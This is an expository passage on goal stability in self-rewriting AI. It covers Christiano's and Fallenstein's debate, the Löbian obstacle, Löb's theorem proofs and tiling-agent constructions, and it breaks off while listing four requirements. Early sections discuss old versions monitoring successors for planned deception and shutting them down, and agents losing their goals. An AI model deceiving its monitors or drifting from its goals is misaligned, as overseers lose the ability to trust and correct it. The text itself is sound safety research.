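
### Later AI may solve the problem

Christiano's main objection was that people may not need to solve the problem in advance. He imagined an agent A that shares human values, expressed by a utility function U, and estimates quantities as well as people do. When A considers creating an agent B, it can estimate the expected value of U if B exists, as it would any other quantity. If A doesn't predictably overestimate or underestimate such quantities, it will judge B's existence correctly, taking into account the danger that B's goal has changed.

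On this view, approving a successor is an ordinary decision under logical uncertainty, which is an agent's uncertainty about consequences of its knowledge that it hasn't worked out. Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they didn't, they could probably safely leave it to a human-level AI.

Christiano considered two ways in which high stakes might undermine this. First, an agent might not be cautious enough, but he thought one with accurate beliefs and the right values would balance reliability and speed correctly. Second, an agent might be so cautious that it refused every risky rewrite, while competitors moved faster and let their systems' values change. Christiano accepted that working out the theory early could save time in the second case. But a human-level AI would be as good as people at building reliable systems,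 so he thought the advance work had limited value.

His proposed safeguards were mostly empirical. The old version would keep running and watch the new one, while several supervisory systems looked for signs of deception. These systems could even monitor the successor's calculation of whether to deceive them. A dangerous bug would have to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goal, and he thought programmers could avoid this specific kind of bug much more easily than bugs in general. He also saw no equivalent of an attacker who searches a secure system for an improbable weakness.

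Christiano considered a subtler danger, that the standards of reasoning people build into the first AI might leave out a valid pattern of reasoning. The AI might then treat that pattern as an error and design successors that reject it too. He doubted this would happen, because an effective reasoner would adopt any pattern that led to correct predictions, just as it learns natural laws.

In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein wrote that Christiano's argument had changed her mind significantly. She now thought the best route might begin with an agent that could do mathematical philosophy as well as people. The agent would make tens of significant improvements to itself and become perhaps 10 or 100 times more capable. Twenty improvements of 30% each, for example, would make it about 190 times as efficient. It would then invent a decision-making method reliable enough for a full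 intelligence explosion.

Fallenstein added a condition that Christiano hadn't mentioned, which was that the first agent needs a clean design that its builders understand. Otherwise, nobody could be confident that the monitors see everything. Each version would watch its successor closely enough to catch it planning deception or making mistakes in reasoning, and would shut it down if necessary. Unlike Yudkowsky, Fallenstein was willing to let the agents fix the bugs they found and continue. She still didn't think this kind of monitoring was reliable enough for an entire intelligence explosion, which might involve a longer series of much more radical changes.

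Fallenstein still had doubts about the first agent. Its builders would need justified confidence that it was pursuing the goals they gave it, and that its reasoning would work on surprising problems nobody had tested. Formal proof can provide both kinds of confidence in many areas, but not in mathematical philosophy, where the agent has to decide which new principles to accept. Fallenstein had imagined an AI that used uncertain reasoning for choices such as which algorithm to use in a database, and something close to proof to check that the finished program met its specification. Christiano's plan relies on uncertain reasoning even for the most critical decision, which is what new principles to accept.

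According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky worried mainly about whether the first agent would have the right goals. She worried more about its reasoning, because she thought a clean design might settle the question of goals: people could inspect it and see that the agent was optimising for whatever it stored in the part of its memory labelled "goals". Yudkowsky initially thought that if an agent proved fifty interesting theorems and leading mathematicians judged them correct and insightful, it would probably keep its goals through an intelligence explosion, whether or not they were good.

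Fallenstein objected that theorem-proving doesn't test everything the agent would have to do. It doesn't test what happens in an "ontological crisis", when an agent discovers that the world doesn't contain the kinds of things its goal refers to, or whether an agent can stop reasoning as though it were separate from the world. She reported that these examples shifted Yudkowsky's view considerably. An agent might also adopt a bad idea so rarely that no test would reveal it, or only after a more intelligent successor suggested it. People cope fairly well with unfamiliar situations, but Fallenstein thought that evolution might have selected human reasoning for robustness, and that a machine might have general intelligence without that robustness.

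In his comments on Fallenstein's post, Christiano agreed that giving the first agent the right goals was the main difficulty. He was less convinced that research on stable self-modification would help with it. He saw good reasoning about successors as part of making good predictions about the world, and didn't give formal proof the special role that she did.

An illustration shows how far the dispute had moved from compounding. Suppose the first agent has an 80% chance of having the right goals and, if it does, a 70% chance of reasoning reliably in new situations. It then makes twenty monitored improvements, each with a one in a thousand risk of losing the goal. The chance of success is

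0.8 × 0.7 × 0.999²⁰ ≈ 55%

Perfectly safe rewrites would raise this only to 56%. On these numbers, almost all of the danger comes from the first agent in the series.

Other commenters worried that a machine excellent at computer science and mathematics but poor at judging risk might redesign itself before it could do the philosophy that Christiano wanted to leave to it. Christiano thought it would be surprising if an AI could understand why other designs were effective but not why its own was.

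Yudkowsky expected AI to help improve AI at a low level before it reached human level, much as compilers save programmers from writing machine code. In a comment under Fallenstein's post, Christiano agreed that the great majority of AI research tasks might be automated by then, but said he would not normally call that self-improvement.

Fallenstein thought a small protected layer, which only people could change, would probably make such help safe. The theorem prover Milawa has a layer of this kind. Milawa can replace its own proof checker if it receives a proof that the new checker accepts only theorems the old one would accept, but the code that makes the replacement stays fixed. But she considered such a layer unsuitable for an AI acting in the world, because it ties the AI to one architecture and assumes a clean boundary between the AI and its surroundings.

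### The four premises after the objections

Premise 1, that an agent will make a very large number of rewrites that could affect its goal, is the weakest. Christiano challenges it directly by counting only tens of such rewrites, as does Salib by suggesting that an agent may decline to improve itself. But the argument doesn't need a billion rewrites. With thirty rewrites and a 1% risk at each, an agent still has a 26% chance of losing its goal.

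The objections from falling risks and shared causes both challenge premise 2, which says that each rewrite carries its own risk and that earlier successes don't make that risk negligible. The premise still holds if the risk levels off above zero, or if the design has a flaw that causes failures too rarely to show up in the early rewrites. It is false for a design that is sound from the beginning, even if no one has proved it sound.

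The possibility of repair weakens premise 3, that a lost goal stays lost. The premise still holds when the fault is in the code that judges rewrites, or when a competent successor protects a changed goal, unless a monitor outside the agent catches the problem.

Christiano's plan to leave the problem to later AI is an objection to premise 4, that only proof or something very like it can provide enough confidence. Fallenstein gave up this premise for the first tens of improvements, provided that the agent making them already has the right goals and reasons well. Neither she nor Christiano had a way to establish that the first agent met these conditions. Fallenstein still wanted something like formal proof for certain critical tasks.

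## How Löb's theorem stops an agent from approving an equal successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a very simple agent that needs a proof before every critical rewrite. They found that it can't approve a successor that uses the same formal system, because it can't prove the successor safe, even though the successor would be exactly as safe as the agent itself. They called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

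The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), describes "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals. Each agent repeats the pattern of the one before, like tiles on a floor.

### An agent with two registers

For example, suppose a computer has two registers, which are places in its memory that each hold one number. The goal is to fill them with two numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Wrong entries cost $1,000, while leaving the registers untouched costs nothing. The right entries are 2 and 6.

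The agent, A1, looks for proofs in a formal system T, which contains ordinary arithmetic and enough axioms about the machine to describe what each action does. As in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, A1 takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that it either reaches the goal or leaves things undisturbed. A1 can prove that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so it may enter 2 and 6. It won't enter 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but multiply to 15, unless T is inconsistent.

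A1 can also build another agent, A0, and let it fill the registers. Suppose A1 can only try pairs of numbers one at a time, while A0 can solve the equation t² − 8t + 12 = 0, whose solutions are 2 and 6. A0 has no real advantage with numbers this small, but if the required sum had forty digits, A1 would not finish in any practical time and A0 would have the answer at once. Like A1, A0 looks for proofs in T and follows the same rule.

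The rule allows actions that leave things undisturbed because A1 may be unable to prove that A0 will succeed. If A0's search finds nothing, A0 leaves the registers alone and loses no money, so A1 only has to prove that A0 won't make a wrong entry.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give the rule a form closer to ordinary decision-making. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component called the suggester that proposes alternatives. The suggester has to supply a proof that its proposal has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if it is invalid. The designers can therefore use a very clever suggester without trusting it. As long as T is sound, the agent does at least as well as it would by always taking the default.

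### Actions the builder can't foresee

A1 might try to work out in advance every entry A0 could make and prove each one safe. In the register puzzle this would mean finding 2 and 6, but A1 could then enter them itself and would not need A0.

MIRI's researchers call the general point the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who found he couldn't write realistically about characters far more intelligent than himself. A weak chess player who could predict every move of a strong program could play those moves and be just as strong. A weak player can still predict that the program will probably win, based on the program's goal and how well it plays.

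MIRI points out that the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent maximises expected utility, violates this principle. To calculate the expected utility of building A0, an agent would average over everything that might follow, which requires already knowing what A0 would choose in every possible situation. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this by giving their agent a definition of expected utility that it only has to prove statements about, not calculate.

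A1 can reason about A0 in the same general way. It might verify that A0's circuit for writing to the registers switches on only when it receives a valid proof. This fact about A0's design holds for every entry A0 might make, including those A1 has never considered. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's formulas, A0's actions appear only in statements that begin "for every action".

### The argument A1 needs

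Let □P be short for "there is a proof of P in T", and let Safe(b) mean that action b either reaches the goal or leaves things undisturbed. A1 would like to approve A0 by the following argument:

1. For every action b, if A0 takes b, then □Safe(b). A1 can prove this by reading A0's code.
2. For every action b, if □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
3. Therefore every action A0 takes is safe.
4. If A0 takes no action, the registers stay untouched.
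5. Therefore building A0 is safe.

Line 2 is the soundness step, the inference from the existence of a proof to the truth of its conclusion. Everything after line 2 depends on this step.

A1 already acts on proofs in T. When it proves that 2 × 6 = 12, it can use that statement directly. When it thinks about A0, though, it knows only that A0 will have found some proof before acting, so it needs a general statement about all the proofs in T. Trusting T looks harmless, since the designers trust it and would otherwise have given the agent a different system. Fallenstein asked in her interview with MIRI why the agent shouldn't trust it too.

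The wrong entries show how much that general statement demands. Line 2 has to hold for every action, so it has to hold for entering 3 and 5:

If T proves that entering 3 and 5 is safe, then entering 3 and 5 is safe.

T can prove that entering 3 and 5 is not safe, because 3 × 5 is 15. The second half of the sentence is therefore false, so the whole sentence is true only if the first half is false too. To prove the sentence, A1 would have to prove that T contains no proof that entering 3 and 5 is safe. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one, so A1 would in effect have to prove that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

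Reasoning within T, A1 can't rule out that A0 will one day prove something false and act on it.

### Löb's theorem

The difficulty goes beyond false statements. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability, and wondered whether it was provable. Löb's answer, published in 1955, was that it is. His proof established something more general:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

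Here T is any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and has axioms that a computer can recognise. The arrow means "if … then".

Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. A mathematician who uses Peano arithmetic might say, without having proved the conjecture, that if Peano arithmetic proves it, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove that statement only if it can prove Goldbach's conjecture itself. If it can't, the mathematician is relying on a belief about Peano arithmetic that doesn't follow from its axioms.

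In March 2015 MIRI published Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to the theorem, to explain why so many of its papers cited a result from 1955. His short answer was that the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

The proof uses three facts about provability.

- **If T proves P, then T also proves □P.** T contains enough arithmetic to check a proof line by line.
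- **T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).** Given a proof of P → Q and a proof of P, one can write them one after the other and add Q as the last line.
- **T proves □P → □□P.** This is the first fact again, now as a statement that T itself can prove.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself. Gödel had shown how to give every sentence a code number, so that statements about numbers can double as statements about sentences. With his method one can construct an L for which T proves

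L ↔ (□L → P)

In words, L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of these lines in turn:

1. L → (□L → P), from the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), by the first fact, since T has proved line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by the second fact.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by the second fact again.
5. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
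6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the supposition □P → P.
8. L, because L is equivalent to line 7.
9. □L, by the first fact, since T has proved line 8.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The supposition is first used at line 7. By line 6, T has proved that if L is provable then P is provable, which holds for any P and does not by itself prove P. The supposition lets T go from "P is provable" to "P", so T proves that if L is provable then P. This statement is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

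The sentence L resembles an old puzzle in ordinary language: "If this sentence is true, then the Moon is made of cheese." Suppose the sentence is true. Then the Moon is made of cheese, because that is what the sentence says follows from its truth. This reasoning shows that if the sentence is true, the Moon is made of cheese. The sentence states exactly that, so it is true, and the Moon is made of cheese. English has no rule to block this argument. T avoids it because L refers to provability instead of truth, and a consistent T can't always infer one from the other.

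Gödel's result about consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be the contradiction 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that T does not prove 0 = 1, which is to say that T is consistent. If T proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

### What would happen if T trusted itself

In this literature, one system "trusts" another when it can prove that whatever the other proves is true. The soundness step requires T to trust itself, at least on statements about which actions are safe.

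If T could prove the soundness step for every action, Löb's theorem would apply to each action separately, and T would prove Safe(b) for every b. It would prove, for example, that entering 3 and 5 is safe and that entering 40 and 1,000 is safe. A1 could then approve A0, but it could also approve anything else, and it might lose $1,000 on the first pair of numbers it considered.

Fallenstein and Soares get an equally absurd result for their agent. If the agent could prove that the proofs of a successor using the same proof system are right, it would also prove that the successor's default policy is the worst possible policy, because every alternative would be at least as good.

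Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes the system inconsistent. Designers can use the self-referential method that produces L to define a system whose axioms include, for every statement P, "if this system proves P, then P". The system is well defined, but the axiom for 0 = 1 lets it prove its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and proves every statement.

If T is consistent, A1 can't use this argument to approve an equal successor. If T instead proves that everything it proves is true, A1 can approve every action, however harmful.

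### What A1 can still do

Despite Löb's theorem, A1 can act on a proof it has found. Once A1 has proved that entering 2 and 6 is safe, it can enter them without first proving anything about T.

A1 can also use another agent's proof, provided it sees the proof. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a hypothetical machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant uses the same formal system as the machine and reports when it has proved the statement the machine needs before it may act. From the report alone, the machine learns that the statement is provable but can't infer that it is true. The machine has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

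Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so A1 could let A0 find the proofs and check each one before allowing the action. But A1 would have to stay in charge permanently, much like the protected layer in Milawa, which stays fixed while the rest of the program changes. In a rewrite, the old program hands over control, so it has to approve the new one before the new one has found any proofs to check.

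The register puzzle has an easier solution. A1 can give A0 a routine that adds and multiplies the two numbers and enters them only if the results are 8 and 12. T can prove that this routine works using only facts about addition and multiplication. A1 then relies on A0's calculations and needs no general belief about A0's proofs. This works because A0 can calculate whether the numbers meet the goal before it enters them. Few goals can be checked this way. An agent redesigning a power station can't directly calculate that the station will run safely for the next fifty years. It has to reason about the design, and its builder has to trust that reasoning.

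### Changing the rule

The problem comes from the gap between "provable" and "true". Designers might therefore try letting A1 take an action if it proves either that the action is safe or that a proof of its safety exists.

Weaver shows that this helps in some cases. The machine could now act on its assistant's report without checking the proof. It could also act when it has a short proof that a longer proof exists, even if the longer one is too long for any computer to write out. Under the original rule, the machine would still have had to produce the longer proof.

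But the new rule doesn't let A1 approve A0. If A0 also follows the new rule, A1 knows only that each of A0's actions is either safe or provably safe. It can't prove either alternative for all of A0's actions, because some may fall under the other. Weaver calls this the problem of disjunctive trust. Allowing more layers, so that A1 may also act on a proof that a proof exists that a proof exists, only adds more alternatives.

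Another of Weaver's cases concerns statements about every whole number. Suppose a machine may act only after proving that a condition holds for every n. It may be able to prove that, for each n, there is a proof that the condition holds for that n, but it still can't conclude that the condition holds for every n. Weaver's example is the condition "n is not the code number of a proof that 0 = 1". For any particular n, either a finite check confirms the condition, or n encodes a proof that 0 = 1, in which case the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including the condition. This reasoning can be carried out within the system, so the system proves that each case is provable. But proving the condition for every n would mean proving its own consistency. Weaver proposes to handle these cases with an additional notion of what an agent is entitled to assert, governed by a weaker logic than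 the usual one.

A more ambitious repair makes the rule refer to itself. An action counts as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, and A1 may take any acceptable action. This is meant to ensure that every chain of proofs ends in an action that is really safe. But by definition, T proves "if T proves that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable" for every action b, which is the premise of Löb's theorem. T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, including entering 3 and 5, and no chain of proofs has to end in a safe action.

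Designers could also give A1 permission to build any agent that it can prove will follow the same rules and use the same system T. A1 would then hand over to A0 without proving that A0's actions are safe, because the designers had decided in advance that such a successor is good enough. That may be adequate for successors of this type, but it fixes the logic and the general design for all later generations. Fallenstein and Soares want a theory that also covers an agent that moves to a very different architecture, such as one spread over many computers, in which no single part does what the original agent did. They want the agent to treat its future versions as an ordinary part of the world and to judge a radical redesign by the same reasoning it uses for every other action. The permission exempts one kind of successor from that reasoning and doesn't help the agent judge other kinds.

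### Handing over to a weaker system

Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness. A stronger system can still prove that a weaker one is sound. Set theory, for example, can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, so an agent that reasons in set theory can approve a successor that reasons only in Peano arithmetic.

A standard way to build a stronger system from T is to add, for every statement P, the axiom "if T proves P, then P". Call the result T+1. Adding the corresponding axioms about T+1 gives T+2, and so on. If A1 uses T+1 and A0 uses T, the soundness step is one of A1's axioms, so A1 can complete the argument for building A0.

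A0 is then at the bottom level, where it uses T and can't approve a successor that also uses T. For A0 to have a successor, A1 would have had to start one level higher. Fallenstein and Soares take the standard axioms of set theory as their lowest system and give the example of an agent that starts at level seven. Each rewrite uses up one level, so the agent can rewrite itself seven times and then has to stop. They note that every level of this tower is consistent if one accepts an extra assumption about very large infinite sets, which mathematicians usually make anyway to show that set theory itself is consistent.

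The successor also loses mathematical ability. When T is Peano arithmetic, an example comes from the number sequences that the logician Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. The first term is a whole number, written as a sum of powers of 2 with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 by a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the second term. The second term is then written in powers of 3, and replacing every 3 by a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the third, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and keeps growing for an enormous number of steps.

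Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can't prove this, although it can prove it for any single starting number. T+1 can prove it for all starting numbers at once, because it can infer that what T proves about each number is true. So if an agent using T+1 builds a successor using T, the successor can't prove a theorem that the agent could. A similar loss occurs at every level of the tower, since each system can prove the consistency of the one below it but not its own.

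### Starting at infinity

A designer might hope to avoid running out of levels by starting above every finite level. The theory T+ω contains all the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on, where ω (omega) stands for the first position after all the whole numbers. An agent that uses T+ω trusts every finite level, so it can approve a successor at any of them, even level one billion.

An agent using T+ω can't approve a successor that also uses T+ω, however, because T+ω, like T, can't prove its own soundness. The agent has to choose a finite level for its successor. There is no upper limit on that level, but the levels count down from there as before.

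The levels continue past ω to ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually to ω + ω and far beyond. Mathematicians call these positions ordinals. An agent at ω + 2 could build one at ω + 1, which could build one at ω, which would then have to choose a finite level for its successor. An agent at ω + ω could choose any level ω + n for its successor, and its descendants would count down to ω and choose a second finite number there. Higher starting points allow more of these choices. But no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so every chain of successors ends after finitely many steps, however high it begins.

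### How much the finite chain matters

A finite chain can still be extremely long. An agent that started at level 10¹⁰⁰ and made a billion rewrites a second for a billion years would use only about 3 × 10²⁵ levels, a negligible fraction of the levels it started with. It could easily make the billion rewrites in Yudkowsky's argument or the tens that Christiano expected. The lost theorems would hardly matter either. Goodstein's theorem, for example, remains provable at every level above the lowest. If running out of levels were the only worry, a designer could solve it by starting the agent at a high enough level.

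The tower has other problems that a high level number doesn't fix. An agent at level 1,000 still can't trust another agent at level 1,000, so two equal agents that work together have the same problem as Weaver's machine and its assistant. An agent also can't rely on its own record that it proved a theorem yesterday. It knows only that the theorem is provable at level 1,000, so it has to check the proof again.

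The agent also has trouble staying as it is. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, as in that of Everitt and colleagues, keeping the present program counts as choosing a successor. To approve that choice, the agent would have to trust its own system at the next step, which it can't do. It therefore has to move down a level even to carry on without improving anything.

The tower's most serious problem is that each successor must have weaker axioms than its builder, whereas in an intelligence explosion each successor is supposed to be more capable. An agent on the tower can build a successor that is faster or better at searching for proofs. But if the agent discovers a good new axiom that would let its successor prove more, it has no way to approve the improvement.

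Fallenstein and Soares thought the tower was not a particularly satisfactory solution but might suggest better ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for a consistent series of systems in which every agent could approve a successor at least as strong as itself.

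## Two logical constructions that get round the obstacle

An agent on the tower eventually runs out of levels because the tower has a bottom. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains two constructions with no bottom, so an agent can approve a successor, which can approve its own successor, and so on forever. Herreshoff found the first and Fallenstein the second.

### A sequence with no bottom

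Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic plus, for every statement P, the axiom "if T₁ proves P, then P". Let T₁ be Peano arithmetic plus the same axioms about T₂, and so on without end. The first agent reasons in T₀, its successor in T₁, and the next successor in T₂. Every agent trusts the system its successor uses. No system has an axiom about itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly.

Exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, even though the definition looks circular (the axioms of T₀ mention T₁, whose axioms mention T₂). Stiennon reports the proof, from MIRI's December 2013 workshop, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. The theories therefore exist, but they are inconsistent.

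*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains that Gödel's theorem already rules out a loop of such theories. If T₀ proved T₁ consistent, T₁ proved T₂ consistent and T₂ proved T₀ consistent, then T₀ could combine the three proofs into a proof of its own consistency. An infinite sequence never returns to its starting theory, so deriving a contradiction from it takes a longer argument.

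Each theory proves that the next one is consistent, by the axiom for P = "0 = 1". If T₁ had a proof of 0 = 1, T₀ could check that proof and would prove T₁ both consistent and inconsistent. So if T₀ is consistent, T₁ is too, and by the same reasoning so is every later theory. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument.

Let E be the statement "from some point in the sequence onwards, every theory is consistent".

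1. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and therefore that all the later theories are. So T₀ proves E, and every other theory in the sequence proves E in the same way.
2. Add E to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The enlarged system can reason that some theory Tₖ is consistent, that Tₖ contains Peano arithmetic, and that Tₖ proves E. Any contradiction that followed from Peano arithmetic and E would also follow in Tₖ, which is consistent. The enlarged system has now proved its own consistency.
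3. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent. In other words, Peano arithmetic proves that E is false.
4. T₀ contains Peano arithmetic, so T₀ also proves that E is false. By step 1 it proves E as well, so it is inconsistent. The same goes for every other theory in the sequence.

Step 2 works only because Peano arithmetic can prove, for every *k* at once, that Tₖ trusts the theory after it. Łełyk and Walsh credit Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with the general result that if a computer can list a sequence of theories, and Peano arithmetic can prove that each theory proves the next one consistent, then the theories can't all be consistent. They also showed that the theories can all be consistent, with each still proving the next one consistent, when Peano arithmetic can't prove that this holds throughout the sequence.

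### Herreshoff's guard

Herreshoff's repair keeps each agent's trust in its successor but stops the agent from proving that the trust continues forever. It uses Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. In the repaired sequence, the axioms of Tₙ read:

If *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then if Tₙ₊₁ proves P, P.

The trust applies only if the first condition holds. An agent can test the condition for any particular number by decoding the number and checking whether the result is a valid ZF proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the condition holds for every number. The first agent checks the number 0 and then trusts T₁ unconditionally. The agent in generation one billion checks the number one billion and then trusts its successor's system. Each agent can therefore complete the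 argument for handing over to its successor.

But Peano arithmetic can't prove that the guard holds for every number, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. ZF itself can't do that, and Peano arithmetic is much weaker. Step 2 of the contradiction therefore fails. The enlarged system proves that some Tₖ is consistent, but it can't rule out that *k* encodes a contradiction in ZF, in which case Tₖ would not trust its successor.

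Blocking one route to a contradiction doesn't rule out others. A consistency proof can start by supposing that ZF is inconsistent. Then some number *n* is the first to encode a contradiction. The guard in Tₙ fails, so its extra axioms do nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is then Peano arithmetic plus trust in Peano arithmetic, which is the first level of the old tower, and T₀ is level *n*. ZF can prove that every finite level is consistent and can carry out the rest of this argument, so it proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

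The contrapositive is that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZF could prove that it is, and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. Therefore, if ZF is consistent, so are T₀ and all the theories after it.

Fallenstein gave a proof of this kind for a related sequence. Logicians also know the technique from Albert Visser. Łełyk and Walsh's version of Visser's construction uses almost the same guard, which requires that no number up to *n* encodes a contradiction in ZF.

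### A false belief about set theory

A strange side effect of the guard is that every agent in the line can prove that ZF is inconsistent. Adding the assumption "ZF is consistent" to every theory in the sequence makes every guard hold at once, so no agent has to check any numbers. Each enlarged theory also proves that the next enlarged theory is consistent, because if T₁ could refute the assumption, then T₀, which trusts T₁, would have to reject it too. The four-step argument then shows that all the enlarged theories are inconsistent, so T₀ without the assumption proves that the assumption is false.

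An agent using T₀ thus proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, but for any specific number, it also proves that this number does not. The two results don't formally contradict each other, because no single proof can combine infinitely many separate checks. The agent also concludes that its line of successors will end, since the generation whose number encodes the contradiction will have no grounds for trusting a successor, but if ZF is consistent, the line never has to end.

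The false belief does no harm in the register puzzle. A consistent system that contains Peano arithmetic gives the right answer to every question that a finite calculation can settle, so no agent in the line will enter 3 and 5.

It can do harm when a goal concerns what will eventually happen. Suppose the agent has to close a leaking valve. It could close the valve itself or start a program that tests 0, 1, 2 and so on for a contradiction in ZF and closes the valve when it finds one. The agent can prove that the program will close the valve, so its rule permits either action, even though the valve will stay open forever if it starts the program.

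A cleverer guard would have the same problem. Suppose the goal is for some agent to press a button at least once, at any time. The first agent considers building a successor and leaving the button to it. The successor will take an action only if T₁ proves that the action leads to a press, and it can always find one because it can press the button itself. The first agent trusts T₁, concludes that a press will follow, and approves the plan. If the successor and every later agent reason in the same way, each has a proof that the button will be pressed, but no agent ever presses it. MIRI's researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

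Łełyk and Walsh show more precisely how much trust is possible. They call a theory 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true statement of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that …", where a finite calculation can check the part after "such that". Pakhomov and Walsh had proved that if a computer can list an endless sequence of theories, they can't all be 2-consistent while each proves that the next is. A theory that fully trusts the next one proves that it is 2-consistent, so an endless sequence of this kind with full trust must contain theories that prove false statements. There are, however, sequences in which every theory is 1-consistent and proves that the next is too. 1-consistency concerns only statements of the form "for every *x* …".

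Łełyk and Walsh also study sequences that no computer program can list. For these sequences, the answer depends on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic. An agent that has to write its successor's program could hardly use such a sequence anyway.

### Trusting the successor less

Fallenstein and Christiano found a way to keep the theories sound by reducing the amount of trust. In Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, the extra axiom of Tₙ is:

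If *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) is consistent, every theory in this sequence is consistent, so the extra axioms are true and the theories prove only true statements.

An agent that knows only that its successor's system is consistent can still trust some of what it proves. Suppose the successor proves that a condition holds for every number. If the claim were false, there would be a counterexample, which the successor's system could also prove, making the system inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, the claim is true. Fallenstein argues that this is enough for a goal like "do not destroy the world", as long as a bounded calculation can settle whether the world survives until any given time. It isn't enough for the goal of pressing the button at some unspecified time.

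Each successor is still slightly weaker than its builder, since the builder can prove the successor's system consistent and the successor can't. But logicians measure a system's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, and ordinals can't decrease forever, so from some generation onwards all the systems have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that this is true from the first generation, but had not had time to check.

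### An unspecified number of steps

In Fallenstein's other construction, parametric polymorphism, every generation uses the same system. The designers add a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) to Peano arithmetic. It stands for a whole number, but no axiom specifies which one. Call the system Tκ. For every statement P, it has the axiom:

If κ > 0 and Tκ proves P, then P holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

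Suppose the goal is that a power station never overheats. An agent may act at step 10 if it proves in Tκ that the station won't overheat from step 10 to step 10 + κ. It wants to hand over to a successor that will follow the same rule at step 11. The successor can always shut the station down safely, so it will find some action that meets the rule. The builder reasons as follows:

1. The successor will act only on a proof in Tκ that the station won't overheat from step 11 to step 11 + κ.
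2. If κ > 0, this holds with κ − 1 in place of κ, so the station won't overheat from step 11 to step 11 + (κ − 1), which is step 10 + κ.
3. If κ = 0, the rule covers only step 10.
4. The builder can check step 10 directly, because nothing happens then except the handover. In either case, the handover meets the rule.

The successor's proof covers κ further steps, but the builder relies on it for only κ − 1, which is enough because the builder started one step earlier.

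Löb's theorem doesn't interfere, because the builder proves only that, if κ > 0, whatever Tκ proves is true, and Tκ can't prove that κ > 0. The designers can't add "κ > 0" as an axiom either. The system would then prove, without any condition on κ, that whatever it proves is true, at least for statements that don't mention κ. Löb's theorem rules this out for a consistent system.

Someone outside the system can see that Tκ is reliable for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the extra axioms are true because their condition fails, so everything Tκ proves is true when κ is 0. If κ is 1, the extra axioms require only that what Tκ proves is true when κ is 0, which the previous step established. The same reasoning works for every larger value.

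An outside observer can therefore take the builder's proof about step 10 + κ, set κ to a million, and conclude that the station won't overheat in the next million steps. The same proof works for any other number, so the station never overheats. The agent can't reach that conclusion by itself. Everything it can prove has to hold when κ is 0, so it can't even prove that its guarantee extends to step 11.

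Unlike Herreshoff's theories, Tκ proves no false statements of ordinary arithmetic. But it is unclear what κ would mean to an agent in the real world, or why an agent should care about what happens by step 10 + κ. The rule also works badly for goals that take time. To approve a plan for pressing the button by step 10 + κ, the agent would need a proof that holds even when κ is 0, so it could approve only an immediate press and would reject a good plan that took ten steps.

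### The four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a self-rewriting agent to meet four requirements:

1. **Indefinitely tiling trust.** The agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, without end and without the strength of their reasoning falling below a fixed level.
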